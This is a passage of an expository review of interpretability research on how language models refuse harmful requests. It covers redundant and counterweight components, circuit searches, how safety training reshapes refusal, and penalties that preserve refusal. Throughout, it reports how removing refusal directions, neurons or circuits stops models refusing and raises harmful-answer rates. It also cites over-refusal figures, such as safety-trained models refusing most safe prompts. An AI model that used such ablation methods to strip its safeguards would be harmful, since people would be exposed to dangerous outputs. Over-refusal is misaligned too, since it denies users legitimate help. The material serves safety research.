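However, the factorization machine learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so its interaction terms describe which pairs of features help classify a prompt, not how the features combine to produce a refusal. Estimating that would require training it to predict the change in the log-odds of refusal after removing many different combinations of features.

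Removing the features selected with this method stopped refusals on many more Llama prompts than removing features selected with a linear probe. Prakash and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. But they chose the factorization machine's features for their similarity to features already known to affect refusal, and they didn't choose the probe's features this way. The comparison would be fairer if both methods started from the same known features.

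### Backups and counterweights

A component that seems to switch on after another is removed may have been counteracting it before the removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on true-or-false questions in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. They reduced the signal in these neurons step by step, instead of deleting it, and measured how much each later component contributed.

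Let λ be the strength of the core signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal, and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A dormant backup would contribute almost nothing until λ fell below some level, and would then switch on. Ahmad and colleagues found a straight line instead:

contribution(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, and 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights because their contribution rises as the core signal falls. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the normal model and as much as +3.9 when the researchers reversed the core signal. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths that the researchers hadn't used for fitting.

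A counterweight changes the arithmetic at the start of this section. Suppose the component that contributes −0.3 has an own value of 0.1 and a slope of −0.4 with respect to the component that adds 1.5. Removing the larger component's signal raises the counterweight's contribution from −0.3 to 0.1:

−1 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.1

The log-odds fall by 1.1, from 1.0 to −0.1, so an ablation study would measure the larger component's effect as 1.1, although its direct contribution is 1.5.

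Researchers could find a counterweight in the intact model by looking for a component that opposes refusal on harmful prompts, but a truly dormant backup shows no sign of its role until another component fails. Nobody knows yet which of the two is more common in refusal. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single-word answer and leave open whether the same law holds for longer text. Frank found a hint of a counterweight in Qwen3-8B, where one later head pushed the output slightly more toward refusal after he removed the gate.

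### Redundancy across layers

Whole layers may also be redundant. A 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B concluded that no single layer is necessary for refusal. Removing each layer's own refusal direction at all 32 layers stopped 97% of refusals. Doing so at every layer except layer 12, which had the largest effect in single-layer tests, stopped 98%.

But this shows only that researchers don't need to intervene at layer 12. What layer 12 adds to the stream reaches layer 13, where the next removal deletes much of it if the two layers' directions are similar. To test whether refusal depends on layer 12, researchers would have to remove what layer 12 adds and leave all the other layers alone.

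In *SoK*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) compared groups of layers in Llama-2-7B. They identified neurons whose activity predicted whether a prompt was harmful, then switched them off in some or all layers. They also shifted the whole stream towards its average on harmless prompts. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to requests it had previously refused.

| Layers changed | Neurons switched off | Stream shifted |
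|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |
| All layers | 46.8% | 92.8% |

The effects of switching off neurons in each of the three groups of layers separately add up to 19.2%, far below the 46.8% from switching them off in all layers. Not all of the difference is an interaction, since 11 of the 32 layers belong to none of the groups. The results are also counts of harmful answers, so effects that add exactly in log-odds could produce the same pattern if the model initially refuses by a wide margin.

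Switching off any one of the three groups of neurons has a small effect on refusal, while switching off all three has a large effect. This suggests that refusal doesn't need all three groups at once, because if it did, switching off any one would stop nearly as many refusals as switching off all three. The groups may be able to replace each other, or each may add a little to a large total. Switching off the groups in pairs and measuring log-odds would help distinguish these explanations.

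When researchers shift the stream, the separate effects add up to 180%, about twice the joint effect. A shift in layers 2 to 8 stays in the stream and reaches every later layer, so further shifts add less. The same layers can therefore seem to back each other up or to duplicate each other, depending on what researchers change.

### When refusal needs two conditions

A refusal can also require two conditions at once, as when Claude's features for making a bomb depended on both the word "bomb" and the request to make one. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found another possible case in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They derived a direction for a compliant persona by comparing the models' activations when playing compliant and non-compliant characters. This direction was far from opposite to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in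 Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

When Zhong and Li strengthened the persona signal, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. Strengthening the refusal direction in an earlier layer didn't restore refusals, but doing so in late layers restored them partly in Llama and fully in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate, so the model can compute a refusal signal without expressing it. In the terms of the earlier table, refusal would need both the signal and the absence of a strongly compliant persona.

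Part of the effect is damage to the model, since 56.2% of Llama's answers were incoherent and only 42.2% counted as compliance. Zhong and Li's main evidence for a specific effect is that refusals returned to 96.8% when they removed the persona direction in one late layer. But they had added it in that same layer, so removing it just undid the change. Their result from two layers later is more informative, because removing the persona direction there brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%.

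The choice of layer also limits what the experiment can show about where a persona interferes with refusal. Zhong and Li introduced the persona signal late in the stack, so it could only interfere from that layer on. A persona that a user describes in the prompt is present from the start and might affect earlier steps too. Removing the persona direction layer by layer on such prompts would test whether the gate operates in ordinary use.

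### The search for a crisp refusal circuit

The components can combine in so many ways that they may not form a circuit small enough to draw as a diagram. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Daniel Tan describes his result as largely negative and doubts that a crisp circuit exists. He wrote the report as an application to MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers. It has no date but cites work from June 2024.

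Tan used three pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests for a manual on assembling a "bomb" or a "table". He measured refusal as the logit of "I" minus the average of all other logits. When he replaced the output of a single attention or MLP block with its output on the harmless prompt, this measure barely changed. He therefore divided the 18 layers into early, middle and late groups and patched all the attention blocks or all the MLPs in a group at one token position.

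Four of these 12 combinations moved the measure at least halfway to its harmless value: the early MLPs at the harmful word, and the middle attention blocks, middle MLPs and late MLPs at the last token. This fits the three-stage hypothesis well, but Tan objects that a group of six MLPs does far more than compute refusal, so it is too coarse to count as part of a circuit.

Tan's closest approximation to a circuit was a set of eight middle-layer heads that attend from the last token to the harmful word. Replacing their activations together moved the measure 90% of the way to its harmless value, and the model answered all three harmful requests. Inserting their activations from the harmful prompts into the harmless ones produced 70% of the difference, but the model refused only one of the three. When Tan also inserted the activations of five heads that attend to the previous token, the effect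 almost disappeared, which suggests that the two groups have opposing effects.

Patching the eight heads on a larger and more varied set of harmful requests moved the measure but didn't lower the refusal rate. In Tan's three pairs, the harmful word is always the last word of the request, and he suspects that these heads matter only for that format. He may therefore have found a reasonably compact circuit for refusing one type of sentence rather than for refusal in general.

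Tan attributes the weak effects of single blocks partly to self-repair, but his evidence doesn't establish this. After he removed the refusal direction from the residual stream at layer 5, its value was almost back to normal by the later layers. His measurements also show that the MLPs in layers 6 to 12 normally write much of the refusal signal, so most of it would return without any repair if they wrote the same amount as usual. To demonstrate self-repair, he would have to show that these layers write more after the removal than before it.

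Tests on three prompt pairs in one small, early model can't rule out a clearly defined circuit, but later searches haven't found a general one either. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, didn't change the refusal rate, though it didn't test the MLPs.

The search method can make a circuit look less definite than it is. Chen and colleagues show that methods based on removing one connection at a time find only some of the connections into an OR gate, and which ones they find can depend on the order of the search. Repeated searches of the same model can therefore produce circuits with little overlap. Chen and colleagues found more consistent circuits in GPT-2 small when they also patched in the opposite direction, from the harmful run into the harmless one.

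### Telling redundancy from a badly chosen component

When removing a component has no effect, the component may be redundant or it may be irrelevant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can always distinguish the two. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects. The difference appears only after the main component is gone, so Gong and colleagues score a candidate B by how much its effect grows when they remove the main components A:

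score(B) = size of B's effect without A − size of B's effect with A

If removing B lowers the log-odds of a safe output by 0.02 while A is present and by 0.9 once A is gone, B is a backup for A. If the drop is 0.02 in both cases, B is irrelevant, at least to what A does.

Gong and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 small's name task, where earlier research had identified the backup heads. Removing the three main heads changed the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

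A candidate could also become important just because the model is already damaged. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much damage removing them caused. Removing these sets instead of the main heads didn't reveal the backups, and the score did slightly worse than chance. The researchers also removed the main heads while holding the suspected backups at their normal output. The correct name's lead then fell sharply, so the change in the backups' output had kept the task working.

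Ahmad and colleagues dispute the word "dormant" for these heads. Of the ten heads in this circuit that their intervention could reach, seven followed their straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. The score can miss counterweights because it compares the sizes of effects and ignores their signs. A counterweight that goes from −0.3 to 0.1 helps compensate for the removal, but it would get a negative score because its effect shrinks in size. Comparing signed effects would detect both kinds of component.

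GPT-2 small doesn't refuse requests, but researchers could run the same test on a chat model such as Phi-4-mini. They could change the other heads from Frank's ten-head experiment first, then the gate as well, and record the log-odds of refusal each time. If changing the gate has a much larger effect after the other heads are changed, and changing unrelated heads that are equally damaging doesn't increase the gate's effect as much, the gate is redundant with the other heads. If the gate's effect stays close to zero whichever heads they change first, the gate was a poor choice for explaining these refusals.

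## What safety training changes in the components

Language models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had only learned to predict text. The base version refused 21% of the harmful instructions and 1% of the harmless ones, while the Instruct version refused 98% and 0%.

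Safety training might create new components, or strengthen and connect components that the base model already has. If the components already exist, developers could perhaps train only those and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### Refusal in base models

A base model can refuse a harmful request because a refusal is a plausible continuation when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. Recent pretraining data may also contain chatbot answers, but these can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refuses about half of harmful requests.

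Developers can influence this behavior during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. In one test, attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time against one version and 1.01% against another, compared with 9.89% against an ordinary base model.

Du and colleagues calculated refusal directions for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B to find out whether trained models refuse the same way as base models. They removed directions on harmful prompts and added them on harmless ones. The table shows how often each model refused.

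| Model | Harmful prompts, no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless prompts, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | – | 59% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |

Removing the base model's refusal direction hardly affected the trained models, so Du and colleagues conclude that training changes this direction. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones worked almost equally well in all three versions.

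But the base direction made the fine-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. Du and colleagues also report that directions from trained models work in base models. So the later layers of a base model can already turn such a direction into a refusal, which fits the view that training connects existing parts.

The base model's direction is also hard to interpret. The model answers most harmful prompts, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts may mainly capture harmfulness. Removing the direction reduced the base model's refusals only from 21% to 17%. The base and trained directions may therefore differ partly because recognizing harm is different from refusing.

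### Why training might produce a single direction

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared OLMo-2-1B at different training stages and found a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning but not in the base model. Labunets suggests that the direction comes partly from the repetitive openings of the refusals in the training data.

The argument starts with the loss on the first token of a refusal. Its gradient with respect to the last layer's activation is

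g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the output vector of the refusal's first token r, and Wp is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training reduces the loss by moving activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", training pushes the activations for bombs, fraud and malware towards the same vector.

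Labunets measures how varied these pushes are by their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one. For the first-token targets, this has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / share of the most common first token

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. In fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the gradients and activations, and with refusals that were harder to remove along a single direction.

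Training may create the dominant direction even if the base model already has some of the mechanisms for refusing. The formula is exact only for the last layer, because the change in earlier layers also depends on how the gradient passes back through the network. A model with 1 billion parameters may also differ from a larger one.

### SafeEvo's search for refusal circuits

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for individual neurons instead of directions. They gave every MLP neuron an on/off switch, called a mask, and learned the switch settings while keeping the model's weights fixed. The search minimises the sum of three terms:

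error of the circuit in writing refusals + error of the rest in writing compliant answers + penalty on the circuit's size

The model has to refuse harmful requests when the circuit's neurons are the only MLP neurons left on, and stop refusing when only the circuit is off. Without the second requirement, the search could keep every neuron. Attention stays on in both cases, so a "circuit" here means a set of MLP neurons working with all the attention heads.

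Yu and colleagues also define a neuron more broadly than usual. They count each output of each of the MLP's three weight matrices as a neuron, so some of their neurons are the MLP's entire contribution to one number in the residual stream.

They found circuits with less than 1% of the neurons in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The circuits refused 100% of harmful test prompts from a different dataset. The intact models refused 48%, 35% and 16%, respectively, and the models without their circuits refused none. The results table lists Mistral as a base model, but the appendix identifies it as the instruction-tuned version, so the evidence about base models comes from Llama and Qwen.

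The 100% result doesn't show that the circuits can recognize harmful requests. The search used only harmful prompts, so a circuit that also refused harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe, would score just as well. With over 99% of MLP neurons off, the model may not be able to write much besides refusals. Yu and colleagues report no test of the isolated circuits on harmless prompts in either the main text or the appendices.

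The test set is also small, with only 50 prompts according to the appendix. Every percentage would then be a multiple of 2, so it isn't clear how figures in the table such as 48.04% and 35.15% were calculated.

Removing the circuits is a better test of whether the models use them. The table shows how often each model refused 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench.

| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
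|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 36% | 1% | 42% |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the circuit had a much larger effect than removing the same number of random neurons. In Qwen, removing random neurons also stopped most refusals and raised the rate of harmful answers from 33% to 64%, while removing the circuit raised it to 89%. Much of the circuit's effect in Qwen could therefore come from general damage to the model. Each model was tested with only one random set of neurons, so it isn't clear how much the control results would vary with other sets.

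Such a search could also assemble a refusal circuit from neurons that normally do something else, because choosing settings for about a million switches is itself a form of training. Researchers could check for this by searching for a circuit that responds to every harmful request with a poem. If that search succeeded just as easily, finding a refusal circuit would be weak evidence of how the model refuses.

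### Different circuits with a shared core

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, they found different circuits. The average overlap was 0.26 on the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their neurons.

This is low for circuits that are supposed to do the same thing, but far above chance. For two random sets that each contain 0.75% of the neurons, the expected overlap is about

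0.0075² / (2 × 0.0075 − 0.0075²) ≈ 0.004

The circuits therefore differ but share a core set of neurons. The neurons outside this core may be interchangeable, which would fit other evidence of redundancy. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may support basic language abilities, which any circuit needs to write a sentence. If so, the shared neurons might have little to do with refusal, even though they are the most reproducible part of a refusal circuit.

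They also tracked the circuit in Llama-3-8B through supervised safety training, starting each search from the circuit at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between successive circuits fell from 0.98 to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The original circuit's overlap with later ones was about 0.60, so if the circuits were equal in size, about three-quarters of the neurons were still the same.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as gradual change in an existing circuit. But much of the continuity comes from the search's starting point, because separate searches of one unchanged checkpoint overlap by only 0.26. The search might also replace some neurons each time even if the model stayed the same. Rerunning it on an unchanged model, starting from a known circuit, would show how much of the change comes from training.

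### Training only the circuit

Safety training often costs a model some general ability, and Yu and colleagues suspect that updates meant for refusal also change weights that other tasks need. They therefore tried limiting safety training to the circuit found in the starting model. For each weight matrix W in the MLPs, the new matrix is

W′ = W + M(BA)

Here BA is the learned update, and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron, so weights outside the circuit can't change. The update is the product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that saves compute and memory.

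They compared this with ordinary LoRA training, which could change all the MLP and attention layers, and with training a random, equally large subset of neurons. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench prompts that got a harmful answer and the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Model and training | Harmful answers: ordinary | Random subset | Circuit | Safe prompts refused: ordinary | Random subset | Circuit |
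|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 16.98 | 18.87 | 5.66 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DPO | 16.98 | 6.92 | 0.63 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 0.63 | 20.75 | 6.92 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, DPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| Mistral, supervised | 0.63 | 9.43 | 2.52 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Mistral, DPO | 16.35 | 37.74 | 7.55 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Training the circuit led to fewer harmful answers than ordinary training in three of the six comparisons, more in two, and the same number in one. The largest improvement was in Llama with DPO, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 16.98% to 0.63%. Training the circuit did clearly worse in Qwen with supervised training, where 6.92% of answers were harmful, against 0.63% with ordinary training.

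Comparing the circuit with random subsets helps show whether its benefit comes from which neurons are trained or just from changing fewer weights. Training the circuit led to fewer harmful answers than training a random subset in five comparisons and tied in the sixth. Over four training runs with different random seeds, harmful answers averaged 5.5% for the circuit and 20.3% for the random subset in Llama, 11.3% and 19.8% in Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% in Mistral. In Llama, the worst circuit run gave fewer harmful answers (8.8%) than the best of 18 random ones (11.3%). The circuit's neurons therefore seem to be better targets for safety training than random neurons.

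The lower rate of mistaken refusals seems to come mostly from changing fewer weights. In four of the six comparisons, training the random subset led to fewer refusals of safe prompts than training the circuit. In Qwen with DPO, the refusal rates were 8.0% with the random subset and 17.6% with the circuit. Maths ability shows a similar pattern. Llama's score on a set of school maths problems fell by 4.6 points after ordinary supervised training, compared with 1.4 points with the circuit and 1.3 with the random subset.

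Training only the circuit did little to reduce harmful answers to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which closely resemble its safe ones. Llama gave harmful answers to 64.5% of them before training, 62.0% after circuit-only training, and 50.5% after ordinary supervised training. Circuit-only training made the model better at refusing typical harmful requests but hardly better at telling similar prompts apart. It rarely refused safe prompts partly because it rarely refused anything that resembled them.

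Training poorly chosen neurons can also make a model refuse too many safe prompts. As a comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the safety neurons identified by an earlier method, SN-Tune, and Llama then gave no harmful answers on HarmBench but refused 86.4% of XSTest's safe prompts.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to confining refusal to one circuit. Each round of training removes the refusal directions found so far and teaches the model to refuse without them, while preserving its behavior on harmless prompts. This should add redundant refusal mechanisms, so that the model still refuses if one fails. Both approaches use knowledge of the components, but they differ on whether refusal should be concentrated.

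### Different training objectives

The components may also depend on how developers teach a model to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety before the answer, and ORPO, which is similar to DPO but doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model.

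They then used activation patching to rank attention heads and MLPs in the five layers with the largest effects. The table shows the top component for each model. The number in brackets is the average rank correlation when they repeated the ranking on resampled prompts, where 1 means the order never changed.

| Model | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (0.75) | MLP in layer 31 (0.81) | MLP in layer 29 (0.63) |
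| Gemma-2-9B | MLP in layer 40 (0.45) | MLP in layer 39 (0.93) | MLP in layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP in layer 32 (0.79) | MLP in layer 31 (0.90) | MLP in layer 32 (0.87) |

In Llama, the top component after supervised training was a head that opposed refusal, with a score of −0.33. A score of 1 means that patching the component fully reproduces the model's behavior on a harmless prompt. With reasoning, the top component was an MLP that supported refusal, at 0.90. In Gemma, many components had similar effects after ordinary supervised training or ORPO, so the rankings were unstable. With reasoning, the effects differed more and the ranking hardly changed.

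The refusal directions differed too. In all three models, the directions from supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal computation.

The difference might partly reflect when the models decide whether to refuse, since a model trained to reason writes its reasoning before it answers and doesn't have to decide at the end of the prompt. But timing is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the trained Llama often refused plainly harmful requests without writing any reasoning first, and its refusal direction still differed from the other two.

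A bigger problem is that resampling prompts doesn't measure how much the components vary between training runs. If two supervised runs with different random seeds also produced different top components, the differences in the table would be weaker evidence for an effect of the objective. Repeating each type of training several times would show whether the differences between types are larger than the differences between seeds.

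The training data weren't fully matched either. Both supervised versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set seems to have had 11,179 prompts, all from BeaverTails. This could help explain why ORPO led to the fewest harmful answers on a set of 2,000 disguised requests. Gemma's rate of harmful answers was 3.4% after ORPO, 38.6% after training with reasoning and 44.2% after ordinary supervised training. Gemma refused 31.6% of XSTest's safe prompts after ORPO, but only 0.8% after training with reasoning.

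Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether they could use their measurements to choose where to intervene. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, strengthening refusal in layers where the refusal direction was large relative to the activations reduced harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2%. Strengthening it in the layers with the largest effects in activation patching reduced them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. General knowledge scores stayed about the same in both cases. A layer can therefore be important for a refusal without being the best place to strengthen it, perhaps because a change made earlier affects more of the later components.

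### Keeping refusal during later training

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, which can weaken refusal even if the new data are harmless. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 examples of reasoning about maths, code and other problems. The rate of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one.

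Probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with 98% accuracy but could no longer predict which prompts the models would refuse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it. However, the models had also learned to reason before answering, so they may have begun to make the refusal decision during the reasoning, where a probe on the prompt wouldn't detect it.

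To prevent the loss of safety, they added a penalty to the training objective. They first calculated a safety direction Ŝ in each layer, the average difference between the original model's activations after a refusal and after a compliant answer to the same harmful request. During training, they measured how far each activation had moved along this direction:

d = (h_new − h_original) · Ŝ

loss = ordinary loss + γ × average of d² over the chosen layers

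If two layers have moved by −6 and 2, the average of d² is (36 + 4)/2 = 20. With γ = 0.5, the value Zhu and colleagues used, this adds 10 to the loss. The penalty doesn't directly restrict movement in any other direction, so the model can still learn to reason.

The penalty applied to layers where fine-tuning had changed activations more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough. In the 3-billion-parameter model, penalising layers 20 to 26 nearly eliminated the changes in activations there, but the model stayed less safe because activations in later layers still changed. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 worked. The table shows the final results, using GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, to measure reasoning.

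| Model | Measure | Original | Reasoning training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 3B | GPQA accuracy | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| 7B | Harmful answers | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| 7B | GPQA accuracy | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The penalty brought safety back to about its original level in both models. It also seems to have reduced GPQA accuracy, which ended slightly below its original value. On competition maths problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 10.4% to 15.0%, while the 3-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed.

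The reason the penalty works is less certain. In the 7-billion model, reasoning training moved all the chosen layers away from refusal, as Zhu and colleagues expected. In the 3-billion model, some layers moved towards refusal and others away from it, and the average shift was close to zero. The penalty also made the 7-billion model write long reasoning less often, and most of the harmful answers after reasoning training had come with such reasoning. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the model using less of what it had just learned.

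The correlation between movement and harm is also puzzling. Zhu and colleagues report that prompts with a larger shift away from refusal became more harmful, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.28. But they define movement away from refusal as negative, so a positive correlation with the increase in harmfulness would mean that larger shifts away from refusal went with smaller increases. They may have calculated the change in harmfulness as the original score minus the new one.

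The same kind of training didn't make every model less safe. Harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B and from 34.0% to 30.7% in Ministral 3 3B, although both models got worse at maths. Harmful answers also fell slightly in two runs with Qwen2.5 14B. Zhu and colleagues tested the penalty only on the two models where reasoning training had caused the problem, and they acknowledge that it still needs matched comparisons with other defences.
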